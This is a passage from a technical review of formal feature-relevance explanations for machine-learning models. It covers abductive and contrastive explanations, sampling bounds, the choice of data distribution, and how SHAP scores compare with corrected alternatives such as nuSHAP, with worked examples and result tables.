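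The theoretical guarantee for this algorithm is very loose. Apart from sampling error, it allows a fidelity error up to 1 + 81k cosh²(κ/2) times the best one, which is about 516 times for k = 5 and κ = 1. Converting from fidelity to relevance multiplies this factor by 4.8, to nearly 2,500. Since the loss between two outputs can't exceed 1, the guarantee is informative only if the best fidelity error is below about 0.0004. None of the average errors in the paper's main experiments is that low.

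### Results against LIME and MAPLE

Koriche and colleagues explained small neural networks trained on eight classification and eight regression datasets, with ten instances from each. The main comparison used five weights, 5,000 samples and κ = 1. LIME also used five weights, but its weighted sum never equalled f(v) in the 160 cases. MAPLE, which uses a random forest to decide which samples count as close to v, failed to match f(v) in 84% of cases. It has no limit on the number of weights, and on one dataset it used 598 on average.

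The table gives average errors on new samples for seven of the datasets:

| Dataset | Fidelity error, mixed-integer | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, mixed-integer | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| credit approval (classes) | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS (classes) | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Nomao (classes) | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| medical charges | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
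| California housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Seoul bike sharing | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| cancer drug response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME often has the lower fidelity error because it searches a larger set of explanations, including those that don't reproduce f(v). But its relevance error is higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3. The gaps are smaller for regression than for classification, and on many datasets they are no larger than the variation between instances.

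The paper attributes LIME's higher relevance error to the fact that its weights aren't required to sum to f(v), but this requirement can't affect the relevance error directly. Unless the sum or f(v) is zero, we could multiply all of LIME's weights by the same number to make them sum to f(v). The explanation would still cover the same inputs, so its relevance error wouldn't change. LIME's disadvantage must therefore come from which features it selects, or from weights that happen to cancel. The requirement may still help the other methods by leading them to select better features.

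However, the bound can fail without this requirement. On the cancer data, LIME's relevance error is 5.2 times its fidelity error, above the limit of 4.8. For the two new methods, the ratio never exceeds 1.95.

Iterative hard thresholding gives nearly the same errors as the exact solver and takes less than 0.15 seconds per explanation, although it runs on a graphics processor and the solver doesn't. Within the two-minute limit, the solver proved its answer optimal for every instance with up to 69 features, but for only two of the 60 instances with 149 or more.

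These errors are measured on artificial inputs. For California housing, the paper splits each of eight numerical attributes into four ranges, with a yes/no feature for each range. A real house has exactly one "yes" per attribute, but the sampling changes each feature independently. At κ = 1, an attribute has exactly one "yes" in about 40% of samples, so fewer than one sample in 1,000 describes a possible house.

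A small relevance error can also correspond to a fairly large tolerance. The housing error of 0.017 means a mean squared change of 0.068, or a typical change of 0.26 on an output scale from −1 to 1. By Markov's inequality, at most 27% of the covered outputs differ from f(v) by more than 0.5. Guaranteeing that 95% are similar would require a tolerance of about 1.17, more than half the output range. The share of similar outputs may be much higher than these bounds guarantee, but the average alone can't show this.

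## Which data distribution is used, and what can samples establish?

The probability of similarity is an average over the inputs in a slice, so it depends on how likely each input is. There are four common choices:

- **Uniform, independent features.** Every value of a feature is equally likely, whatever values the others take.
- **Independent draws from the marginals.** Each feature takes its values as often as it does in the data, but independently of the others.
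- **The data's conditional distribution.** The free features vary as they do among real cases that share v's values on S.
- **A finite dataset.** Only the recorded rows count, usually with equal weight.

### A feature the model never reads

Suppose f(x) = 10x₁, with two yes/no features, v = (1, 1) and a tolerance δ of 1. The model ignores feature 2, but in the data x₂ always equals x₁, perhaps because two forms ask the same question. Both features are 1 in 70% of cases. The table gives the probability of similarity:

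| Features fixed | Uniform, independent | Independent marginals | Data distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The values in the last column come from a dataset whose rows follow the same pattern. In that dataset, fixing feature 2 guarantees the output because every row with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1.

If we require an expected value of 1, {1} is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive explanation under both independent distributions. Under the data distribution, {1} and {2} are both abductive explanations, and the only contrastive explanation is {1, 2}, because no real case differs from v on just one feature.

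If the features are independent, an abductive explanation can't include a feature the model never uses. Fixing such a feature doesn't change how the others vary, so the probability of similarity stays the same and we can drop the feature.

The two answers are correct for different questions. If we know only that an applicant has x₂ = 1, we can use the data distribution to correctly predict an output of 10. For an applicant who wants to know what to change, the independent distributions correctly identify feature 1, because changing feature 2 alone would not affect the output.

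### The case for each distribution

A uniform distribution requires no data, and anyone can reproduce the result. It isn't neutral for continuous features, though, because it depends on the range and the scale. If income is uniform between 0 and 1,000,000 dollars, 90% of applicants earn more than 100,000. If income ranges from 1,000 to 1,000,000 dollars and its logarithm is uniform, only a third do.

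Drawing from the marginals gives common values more weight and is almost as simple. But it still combines values that never occur together.

The conditional distribution avoids impossible combinations and describes what happens to real applicants, but it is harder to estimate and mixes the model's behaviour with correlations in the data. For example, an explanation could attribute a model's rejections to native language even though the model uses only nationality, which would be a serious flaw in an audit for discrimination.

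The choice of distribution also affects tests of existing explanations. These tests often remove or replace the features outside the explanation and run the model again. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* cites criticism from studies of text, images, tables and graphs that the replacement inputs can be unrealistic and that the results depend on how the tester fills in the removed features. Proposed remedies include averaging over plausible replacements and retraining the model on incomplete inputs.

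The better default is an independent distribution for claims about what the model does and the conditional distribution for claims about what happens to real people. Calculating both is often worthwhile, because a set that qualifies only under the conditional distribution depends on a correlation.

### Constraints between features

We can also exclude impossible inputs without assigning probabilities to the rest. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) consider a classifier that returns 1 if either of two yes/no features is 1. For the input (0, 0), the only abductive explanation contains both features. But if x₁ = 1 never occurs with x₂ = 0, fixing x₂ at 0 also fixes x₁ at 0, so {2} is enough to explain the output. They prove that every abductive explanation contains one that is minimal under the constraints.

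Constraints can also add redundant explanations. With the same constraint, a model that reads only feature 1 has two abductive explanations at (0, 0), {1} and {2}. The number of redundant explanations can be very large. Suppose a model reads only the last of 21 yes/no features, and that feature is 1 exactly when at least ten of the others are. If all 21 features are 1, any ten of the first 20 guarantee the output, so there are 184,756 explanations besides {21}.

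Cooper and Amgoud remove the extra explanations by comparing which possible inputs each one covers. They discard an explanation if another covers all the same inputs and more. In the two-feature example, x₁ = 0 covers (0, 0) and (0, 1), while x₂ = 0 covers only (0, 0), so they discard {2}. This makes the computation harder, since checking the condition is complete for a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than coNP.

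This doesn't help when x₂ always equals x₁, because both explanations then cover the same inputs. The strictest version of the method keeps one explanation from each such group, and it could keep the one that uses the feature the model never reads. To tell them apart, we have to inspect the model or run it on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ.

### The trap in a finite dataset

Létoffé and colleagues also define both kinds of explanation for a sample of inputs and outputs. The conditions, including the tolerance, are the same as before, but they apply only to the rows in the sample.

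Checking a set this way is fast, however complex the model is. Cooper and Amgoud show that, with m rows and n features, the check takes time proportional to mn, and finding a subset-minimal explanation takes time proportional to mn².

However, the result can be meaningless when features are continuous. Suppose a dataset of house prices records floor area so precisely that no two houses share a value. If we fix the floor area, the only matching row is the house itself, so floor area alone explains the price at any tolerance. The same is true of any other feature whose value is unique to the house, even a serial number.

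If every other row differs from v on every feature, each feature is an abductive explanation on its own. The full set of features is the only contrastive explanation, provided that some row has a dissimilar output. We would get these explanations for any model.

Gaps in the data can cause the same problem with yes/no features. Cooper and Amgoud give a classifier that returns 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if features 3 and 4 are both 1. For the all-ones input, the abductive explanations over all inputs are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. In their sample of six rows, feature 1 alone is enough to guarantee the output, because every row with feature 1 equal to 1 also has feature 2 equal to 1.

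We can reduce the problem by fixing a range instead of an exact value, or by requiring a minimum number of matching rows. If we can run the model, we can also copy v's fixed values into every row and calculate new outputs. In the copied-feature example, this sets x₂ to 1 everywhere but leaves x₁ as it was, so the share of similar outputs is 0.7 instead of 1. However, the new rows may describe impossible cases.

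### Which errors can a sample make?

A weak abductive explanation that holds for every input passes on any sample, because it holds for every row. Sets that fail on other inputs can also pass, and adding rows can only rule sets out. A set that is minimal on the sample may therefore not be an explanation over all inputs, and an explanation that is minimal over all inputs may not be minimal on the sample, because it may contain a smaller set that passes there.

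Contrastive explanations computed from a sample are more reliable than abductive ones. A row with a dissimilar output is a real counterexample, so every weak contrastive explanation on the sample is also one over all inputs. The explanation may still include unnecessary features if the sample has no row with a dissimilar output that changes fewer features.

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that no method can guarantee all of the following for explanations made from the instance's own values:

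- Every instance has an explanation.
- Every explanation is subset-minimal on the sample.
- Explanations of two different classes never match the same input.

A sample of three rows is enough to show the conflict:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 0 | B |
| 0 | 0 | C |

The only minimal explanation of the first row is x₂ = 1, and the only one of the second is x₁ = 1. The input (1, 1) isn't in the sample, but it matches both explanations, so one implies class A and the other class B.

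A dataset of 101 zoo animals, described by 16 features and divided into seven classes, illustrates the options. "Gives milk" explains why an antelope is a mammal, and "has feathers" explains why a crow is a bird. These explanations conflict because a feathered animal that gives milk would match both. If we keep only explanations that can't conflict with any other, one minimal choice for the antelope includes 14 of the 16 features.

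Alternatively, we can train a decision tree that agrees with the model on every row and explain the tree. The antelope's explanation is then "gives milk", and the crow's is "gives no milk and has feathers". These explanations are short and don't conflict, but they are guaranteed only for the tree, which may differ from the model outside the sample.

These results apply when the outputs are classes. With a tolerance δ, two explanations for different outputs can match the same input even if both hold for every input. Let f(x) = x₁ + x₂, with features that are 0 or 1 and a tolerance of 1. Fixing x₁ = 0 explains the output 0 at (0, 0), and fixing x₂ = 1 explains the output 2 at (1, 1). The input (0, 1) matches both explanations, and its output, 1, is within the tolerance of both 0 and 2. An overlap proves that at least one explanation is false only if the two original outputs are more than 2δ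 apart.

For text and graphs, a sample can prove that no explanation exists. In a table, the full set of features always guarantees the output. But when explanations are strings of consecutive words, no part of the positive review "great" guarantees a positive classification, because the negative review "not great" contains the whole of it. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* finds such pairs in nine of ten datasets of text, proteins and molecules.

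### Estimating the same-decision probability

Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, estimate the conditional distribution from data, including data with continuous features. They extend the "same-decision probability", originally a measure for classifiers, to regression:

P((Y − y)² ≤ t | the features in S keep their values from v)

Here y is the output to explain and Y is the output for a random case. This is the probability that Y is similar to y, with tolerance δ = √t.

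Y can be the model's prediction or the real outcome in the data. If Y is the real outcome, the explanation describes the data instead of the model. Even fixing every feature may then give a probability below 1, because cases with the same feature values can have different outcomes.

To calculate the probability, they subtract the share of outputs at or below y − δ from the share at or below y + δ. (This leaves out any output exactly equal to y − δ, although the definition counts it as similar.) They estimate both shares with a random forest, which averages many decision trees:

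1. Train the forest on all the features.
2. Send v down each tree. At a test on a feature in S, follow v's branch. At any other test, follow both branches.
3. Send the training rows down in the same way, and select those that reach every leaf that v reaches.
4. Calculate the two shares among the selected rows in each tree, and average them over the trees.

For example, suppose a tree first tests whether income is above 2,000 dollars. It then tests whether savings are above 500 dollars on the low-income side, and above 1,500 dollars on the high-income side. If an applicant has savings of 1,000 dollars and we fix only savings, we follow both income branches. We select the rows with savings above 500 dollars and at most 1,500 dollars, whatever their income.

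The forest therefore replaces an exact value with a range, which avoids relying on a single matching row. We then have to assume that outputs have much the same distribution throughout the range.

### When does the estimate converge?

Amoukou and Brunel prove that the estimated distribution of outputs approaches the true one as the number of training rows n grows. With probability 1, the largest error in the share of outputs at or below any given value goes to zero. The theorem has three main assumptions:

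- Given all the features, the output has a continuous distribution function, so no single value has positive probability.
- Within each leaf, the distribution of outputs varies less and less as n grows.
- Each leaf contains at least on the order of √n (ln n)^β rows for some β above 1, and the number of trees grows no faster than a power of n.

The first assumption fails if Y is the model's own prediction, because f(x) is a single number once all the features are fixed, so its distribution function jumps from 0 to 1. Amoukou and Brunel present the method as suitable for explaining models too, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover that use. Weakening the assumption to require continuity only when the features in S are fixed wouldn't help if the model is a random forest, because its output takes only finitely many values.

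Their simulation suggests that this matters. It has 100 features, and the output is x₁ + x₂ if x₅ is at most 0 and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. The largest error in the estimated distribution function averages 0.26 with features 1, 2, 3 and 5 fixed, but about 0.01 with only two features fixed. A likely reason is that the four features determine the output in about half of cases, which creates the kind of jump that the theorem excludes. The error in the probability of similarity may be smaller, since that probability depends only on the distribution function's values at y − δ and y + δ.

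The theorem also gives no margin of error for a particular dataset. With 10,000 training rows, the formula in the experiments sets the minimum leaf size at only 11 rows.

Amoukou and Brunel keep the search manageable by considering only the ten features that the forest uses most often, which leaves 1,024 sets. They recommend a probability threshold τ of 0.9 and a tolerance based on the range that contains the middle 90% of outcomes for cases like v. When outcomes are noisy, fixing every feature puts about 90% of them in this range by design, so even the full set barely reaches the threshold.

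### Results on synthetic and real data

The first experiment uses the same 100-feature data. Only three features matter for each instance: feature 5 and the pair it selects. INVASE, one of the methods in the table, uses neural networks to choose features. SHAP and LIME were set to select three.

| Method | Relevant features found | Selected features that were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| same-decision probability | 99% | 2% |
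| INVASE | 99% | 87% |
| SHAP | 73% | 27% |
| LIME | 50% | 49% |

The correlation between features is only about 0.14, so this experiment doesn't test what happens when one feature is nearly a copy of another.

Amoukou and Brunel also extend each explanation to a rule that gives a range for each feature. The estimated probability reaches the threshold at every point within these ranges. They combined these rules into a single model of hourly bike rentals. The rules used 4.5 features on average and covered 78% of the test cases. Their mean error was 29 bikes, compared with 25 for the original forest.

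The last comparison is with Anchors on three classification datasets. "Coverage" is the share of new cases that match a rule, and "correct" is the share of those matching cases that got the same output as the explained instance.

| Dataset | Correct, their rules | Correct, Anchors | Coverage, their rules | Coverage, Anchors | Average length, their rules | Average length, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
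| COMPAS | 95% | 92% | 30% | 23% | 1.6 | 1.83 |
| health survey | 97% | 96% | 41% | 31% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| employee attrition | 95% | 95% | 76% | 74% | 1.15 | 0.82 |

On the attrition data, Anchors is as accurate as Amoukou and Brunel's method and has shorter rules on average, although they describe their own rules as consistently better. The average length of the Anchors rules is below 1, so some of them have no conditions. Amoukou and Brunel's method has a clearer advantage in stability. When they added slight noise to an instance 50 times, Anchors produced 7 to 14 different rules on average, depending on the dataset, while their method produced 1.1 to 1.5.

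*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* samples artificial inputs near v, so it doesn't need to estimate the data distribution. For its exact method, the required sample size grows only logarithmically with the number of features and doesn't depend on the concentration κ. For its faster method, the bound on the sample size is about 19 times as large at κ = 3 as at κ = 1.

### How many draws are enough?

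If we can draw independent inputs from the slice, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works for any model and any number of features. To estimate one probability within ε, with a chance of error of at most α, it is enough to draw

ln(2/α) ÷ (2ε²)

inputs. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, this is about 18,400 draws. Halving the error to 0.005 takes four times as many. The formula is cautious, and if the true probability is near 0.95, a standard approximation suggests that about 1,800 draws are enough for an error of 0.01.

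If a share q of all outputs is dissimilar, the chance that n draws include none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 3,000 draws, this chance falls below 5% once q is above about 0.1%. So if all 3,000 sampled outputs are similar, we can be 95% confident that q is no higher than about 0.1%.

No finite number of draws can prove that the share of dissimilar outputs is zero. If one output in a million is dissimilar, 3,000 draws will miss it 99.7% of the time, and a million draws will miss it 37% of the time. To establish an expected value of exactly 1, we have to check every input in the slice or use a proof, such as a solver's certificate.

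These numbers count draws from the slice. If the features are independent, we can fix the features in S at their values in v and draw the rest. Under the data distribution, we need rows that match v on S. If one row in 1,000 matches, collecting 18,400 matches takes about 18.4 million rows.

### Testing many feature sets

Searching for an explanation means testing many sets, and some will pass by luck. Suppose we test 1,024 sets with 1,000 draws each at a threshold of 0.95. If the true probability is 0.94 for every set, none should pass, but we would expect about 100 to pass. Choosing the shortest set that passes then favours sets that passed by luck.

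The simplest correction divides the allowed chance of error by the number of sets. Since the sample size depends on the logarithm of that number, the extra cost is moderate. For an error of at most 0.01 on every set at once, with 95% confidence overall:

| Sets covered | Draws for each set |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18,400 |
| 1,024 (all sets of 10 features) | 53,100 |
| 1,048,576 (all sets of 20 features) | 87,800 |

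The deletion procedure tests only 20 sets in one pass over 20 features, but each result determines which set it tests next. If we reuse the same draws, we should correct for every set it could have tested. If we take fresh draws for each test, correcting for 20 tests is enough, and each test needs about 33,400 draws.

It is more efficient to search with one sample and then test only the final set on about 18,400 fresh draws. If the observed share is at least 0.96, we can be confident that the true probability is at least 0.95. To show that the explanation is also minimal, we would have to show that every smaller set falls below the threshold. Sampling may not be able to show this if a smaller set is very close to the threshold. *Unifying Formal Explanations* leaves open how to preserve minimality when the probabilities are only approximate.

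### When the data change

A probability estimated on last year's applicants may be wrong for this year's. Suppose 5% of the applicants in a slice are self-employed, and all of their outputs, and no others, are dissimilar. The probability of similarity is then 0.95. If the self-employed share grows to 25%, the probability falls to 0.75, although the model hasn't changed. More generally, if no input in the slice becomes more than r times as likely, the share of dissimilar outputs can grow by at most a factor of r.

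A change that is small relative to the whole dataset can be large among the inputs that match an explanation. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants match an explanation and all 20 have similar outputs. Adding 20 matching applicants with dissimilar outputs enlarges the dataset by only 2%, but lowers the probability that a matching applicant has a similar output from 1 to 1/2.

The copied-feature example is especially fragile. If the two forms stop agreeing, fixing x₂ no longer determines x₁, and the probability could fall from 1 to 0. Fixing x₁ still guarantees the output, because that explanation holds for every input. Such a guarantee survives any change in how common the inputs are, as long as they stay within the feature domains. Retraining changes f itself, so even a proof for every input has to be repeated.

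## What do these explanations show about SHAP scores?

Abductive and contrastive explanations select features, whereas SHAP scores give every feature a number. The numbers are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features. The value of a set S is E[f | S], the expected output when the features in S keep their values from v. Suppose we fix the features one at a time in some order and credit each with the change in expected output when we fix it. A feature's SHAP score is its average credit over all possible orders. With m features, this is:

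score of feature i = sum over all sets S without i of (|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! ÷ m!) × (E[f | S ∪ {i}] − E[f | S])

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The scores of all the features add up to f(v) minus the average output.

Létoffé and colleagues introduced the expected-value definitions to test SHAP scores on regression models. Earlier counterexamples used classifiers, and critics could object that SHAP then has to treat class labels as numbers. They test whether a feature's score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant, meaning that it occurs in no abductive explanation.

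### A score of 0 for the only relevant feature

The four-input model with α = 1/4 fails this test completely. Its expected output is 3/4 with nothing fixed, 1 with feature 1 fixed, 5/4 with feature 2 fixed and 1 with both fixed. There are only two orders to average over:

| Order | Credit for feature 1 | Credit for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 2, then 1 | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 |
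| average (SHAP score) | 0 | 1/4 |

At a tolerance δ of 1/4, feature 1 is the only relevant feature, but its SHAP score is 0 and feature 2's is 1/4. For other values of α, the scores are 0 and α, so feature 2's score can be arbitrarily large.

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé and colleagues set the tolerance for this model to 1/2. That makes both features relevant, although the explanations they report contain only feature 1. With both features relevant, feature 1's score of 0 would still fail the test, but feature 2's score of 1/4 would pass.

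Another version of SHAP sets the free features to their values in a single reference input instead of averaging over them. The same paper shows that this version can also fail. Let f(x) be 1 if x₁ = 1 and 2x₂ otherwise, with v = (1, 1) and the reference input (0, 0). The outputs are 0 with nothing fixed, 1 with feature 1 fixed, 2 with feature 2 fixed and 1 with both fixed. Feature 1 again scores 0, and feature 2 scores 1.

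### Continuous and smooth models

Because a model with four inputs and three different outputs may seem too artificial to matter, Létoffé and colleagues also compute the scores for their model with two continuous features. The expected outputs are 1/2, 1, 3/2 and 1, in the same order as before, so feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores 1/2.

That model still jumps at x₁ = 1/2, and they go on to construct one that is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that the output can change by at most a constant times the change in the input. Researchers often use this property to make models robust against adversarial examples. Both features range from 0 to 2, and v = (1, 1). For α = 1/4, their formulas simplify to:

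| | x₁ at most 1 | x₁ at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ at most 1 | x₁ | 2x₁ − 1 |
| x₂ at least 1 | x₁ + 7(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) | 2x₁ − 1 − (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) |

If x₁ = 1, every formula gives 1, so fixing feature 1 guarantees the output. The expected outputs are the same as in the four-input model, and so are the scores, 0 and 1/4. Létoffé and colleagues choose α = 1/4 for this model in their 2026 overview but list the expected outputs for α = 1/2.

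For differentiable models, the 2024 paper only sketches a construction. It replaces the function near each kink with a polynomial that joins smoothly and keeps the average unchanged. This gives a model with any chosen number of derivatives, although the paper's conclusion refers to functions with infinitely many. A simpler example covers that case. With the same two features and the same v, let

f(x) = 1 + (3/4)(x₁ − 1)²(1 − 6(x₂ − 1)²).

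Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1. The average of (x − 1)² between 0 and 2 is 1/3, so the expected outputs are again 3/4, 1, 5/4 and 1, and the scores are 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂. The polynomial is Lipschitz-continuous on this domain and infinitely differentiable, so a feature whose value guarantees the output can score 0 even in a smooth model.

### How common are these mismatches?

Finding counterexamples doesn't show how common they are. In *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) counts mismatches for all 65,536 functions that map four yes/no features to a yes/no output. Each function has 16 instances. The last column divides his counts by the total number of instances. The result is an upper limit on the share of instances with a mismatch, because one instance might contribute several.

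| Mismatch | Functions with at least one | Share of instances, at most |
|---|---|---|
| an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 75% |
| an irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.7% | 10% |
| a relevant feature scores 0 | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score and a relevant one scores 0 | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| an irrelevant feature has the largest score, ignoring signs | 1.9% | 0.2% |

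Irrelevant features commonly get nonzero scores, but the complete reversal in the four-input model is rare. These rates come from counting every function equally. Trained models are not a random sample of functions, so the rates in practice could be higher or lower.

### Scores based on the probability of similarity

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the expected output used in it. Their first replacement is the probability of similarity, E[σ | S]. In the four-input model with a tolerance of 1/4, fixing feature 1 raises this probability by 1/2 whether it is fixed first or second, and fixing feature 2 never changes it. The scores are therefore 1/2 and 0, which is consistent with feature 1 being relevant and feature 2 irrelevant.

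But this doesn't work for every model. Suppose the output is 5 at (0, 1) and 1 at the other three inputs, with v = (1, 1) and a tolerance of 1. Only (0, 1) has a dissimilar output, so feature 1 is again the only relevant feature.

| Features fixed | Probability of similarity | Weak abductive explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 1/2 | no |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | yes |

The probability falls by 1/4 if feature 2 is fixed first and doesn't change if it is fixed second. Feature 2's score is the average of these changes, −1/8, although the feature is irrelevant. Feature 1 scores 3/8. The negative score results from the same lack of monotonicity that causes trouble for probability thresholds below 1.

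An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score in absolute value. One of the yes/no classifiers in the December 2024 paper returns 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly one of features 1 to 3 is 0, and 0 otherwise. For v = (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0. Changing any one of the first three features changes the output, so the only abductive explanation is {1, 2, 3} and feature 4 is irrelevant. When scores are based on the probability of similarity, features 1 to 3 each score 23/192, while feature 4 scores −33/192. For a yes/no classifier, these scores are the same as the ordinary SHAP scores, except that the sign may be reversed. Using them instead of the ordinary scores therefore can't remove any of the mismatches in the table of four-feature functions.

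This option can leave the problems in place even for classifiers with more than two classes, although Marques-Silva describes it as a compromise that removes them for all but two-class classifiers. If we give the model with outputs 1 and 5 a third yes/no feature that can turn the 5 into a 6, the model has three different outputs, but σ is unchanged and feature 2 still scores −1/8.

Létoffé and colleagues also built sSHAP, a version of the SHAP tool that explains σ instead of the original model. They tested both tools on six small decision trees with 112 instances in total, and counted cases where an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one. SHAP produced 43 such mismatches and sSHAP produced none. The score of −1/8 would not count as a mismatch, because its absolute value is smaller than feature 1's 3/8.

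### Scores based on weak abductive explanations

The second option gives a set the value 1 if it is a weak abductive explanation and 0 otherwise. In both two-feature models above, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. In the four-feature classifier, features 1 to 3 score 1/3 each and feature 4 scores 0.

A feature's score is now the share of feature orderings in which fixing that feature completes a weak abductive explanation. Political scientists have used the same formula, the Shapley–Shubik index, since 1954 to measure how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The scores add up to 1, unless the empty set is already an explanation, when they are all 0.

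Létoffé and colleagues compare the options on three properties:

| Property | Expected output | Probability of similarity | Weak abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| works for classes that aren't numbers | no | yes | yes |
| doesn't change if we rename the outputs | no | yes, with exact equality | yes, with exact equality |
| is 0 for exactly the irrelevant features | no | no | yes |

The proof of the last property relies on monotonicity, which makes every credit 0 or 1. If feature i gets a credit of 1, some set qualifies with i but not without it. We can reduce that set to an abductive explanation, which must contain i. If an abductive explanation contains i, then i gets a credit of 1 when we fix the explanation's other features first and then i. A score based on weak contrastive explanations is always the same, because a feature that completes an abductive explanation in one order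 completes a contrastive one in the reverse order.

The proof covers discrete features, and the result can fail for continuous ones. For the model that jumps on the line x₂ = 0, with v = (0, 0), neither feature is relevant under the expected-value condition, but their scores are 1/2 and −1/2. Under the "for every input" condition, only feature 1 is relevant, and the scores are 1 and 0.

The second property, which they call value independence, needs a qualification for regression. Their proof assumes that renaming a model's outputs doesn't change σ. This is true if only equal outputs count as similar, but with a positive tolerance, similarity depends on the distances between outputs, which renaming can change. In the four-input model, changing the output 3/2 to 6/5 brings it within 1/4 of f(v), and the scores change from 1 and 0 to 1/2 each.

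Value independence is also a more natural requirement for classes than for numbers. Marques-Silva gives two decision trees that differ only in whether two of the classes are called 4 and 7 or 2 and 3. Feature 1's SHAP score is 0 for the first tree and 0.278 for the second, which is hard to defend if the numbers are only names. If they were prices, the two trees would predict different prices, and a score could reasonably reflect that.

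### What the corrected scores leave out

The linear model with weights 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, explained at the input where every feature is 1, shows what we give up. With all inputs equally likely, each SHAP score is half the feature's weight. The other rows use weak abductive explanations:

| Score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| corrected, tolerance 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
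| corrected, tolerance 1 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| corrected, tolerance 1.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| corrected, tolerance 3.5 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| corrected, tolerance 6 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

SHAP ranks the features by weight here, which is what most people would want. The corrected scores don't do this at any of these tolerances, because each row contains ties. The corrected scores also have no units or sign, so they can't show whether a feature raises or lowers a price. But unlike SHAP scores, they don't depend on how likely the inputs are, as long as every input has positive probability.

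### nuSHAP

The corrected scores can also be harder to compute. For one family of logical circuits, ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the scores based on weak abductive explanations is NP-hard, because those scores would show which features are relevant. They give a polynomial-time method for models written out as complete tables, which are practical only for very few features.

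Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore estimate the scores with a tool called nuSHAP, using a sampling method from 2009:

1. Choose a random order of the features.
2. Fix the features in that order and find the one that completes a weak abductive explanation.
3. Give that feature a credit of 1 and all the others 0.
4. Repeat many times and average the credits.

In the linear model at a tolerance of 1.5, the order 3, 1, 4, 2 gives the credit to feature 2, because {1, 2} is the only abductive explanation and feature 2 completes it. An irrelevant feature never gets credit, so its estimate is exactly 0. A relevant feature's estimate can also be 0 if the feature gets no credit in any of the sampled orders.

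In the experiments, each estimate had to be within 0.0015 of the true score with a probability of at least 98.5%. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this with about 1.1 million random orders. The margin is small for ten features, but for an image with 784 pixels it is larger than the average score, which can't exceed 1/784, or about 0.0013.

An exact solver would usually be too slow to test so many sets, so for large models nuSHAP uses the faster check against a sample of inputs and outputs. The same procedure can use an exact check where one is fast enough, which the 2026 overview recommends for several families of classifiers.

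Marques-Silva and colleagues say nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead, but when it is computed from a sample, the guarantee covers only relevance in that sample. In the earlier example, the model uses only feature 1, but feature 2 always equals feature 1 in the data, so each feature scores 1/2. SHAP computed as if the features were independent would correctly give feature 2 a score of 0. If every dissimilar row differs from v on every feature, as can happen with precise measurements, all the features get the same nuSHAP score. Marques-Silva and colleagues assume that real-valued features have been divided into ranges, which makes this less likely.

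### How different are the rankings?

They compared nuSHAP with the SHAP tool on 11 classification datasets, using the same samples for both. For each instance, they measured how well the two rankings agreed on the top five features, with most of the weight on the first few. The table gives average agreement and run times for six of the datasets:

| Dataset | Model | Features | Agreement | SHAP | nuSHAP |
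|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | under 0.1 s | 1.5 s |
| mux6 | decision tree | 6 | 0.70 | under 0.1 s | 1.5 s |
| adult income | logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 3.4 s | 1.9 s |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 | 0.5 s | 2.7 s |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 28.2 s | 1.7 s |
| handwritten digits | neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 281.3 s | 48.9 s |

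Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that the two sets of scores are essentially uncorrelated. This fairly describes the results for the digits and coil2000, but not for iris or mux6. They are also surprised that agreement never reaches 1, but with their choice of weights and the usual formula cut off after five places, two identical rankings score only 0.97, or 0.94 if there are four features. The highest agreement they report is 0.97 for mux6 and 0.94 for iris, so the rankings probably matched perfectly on some instances.

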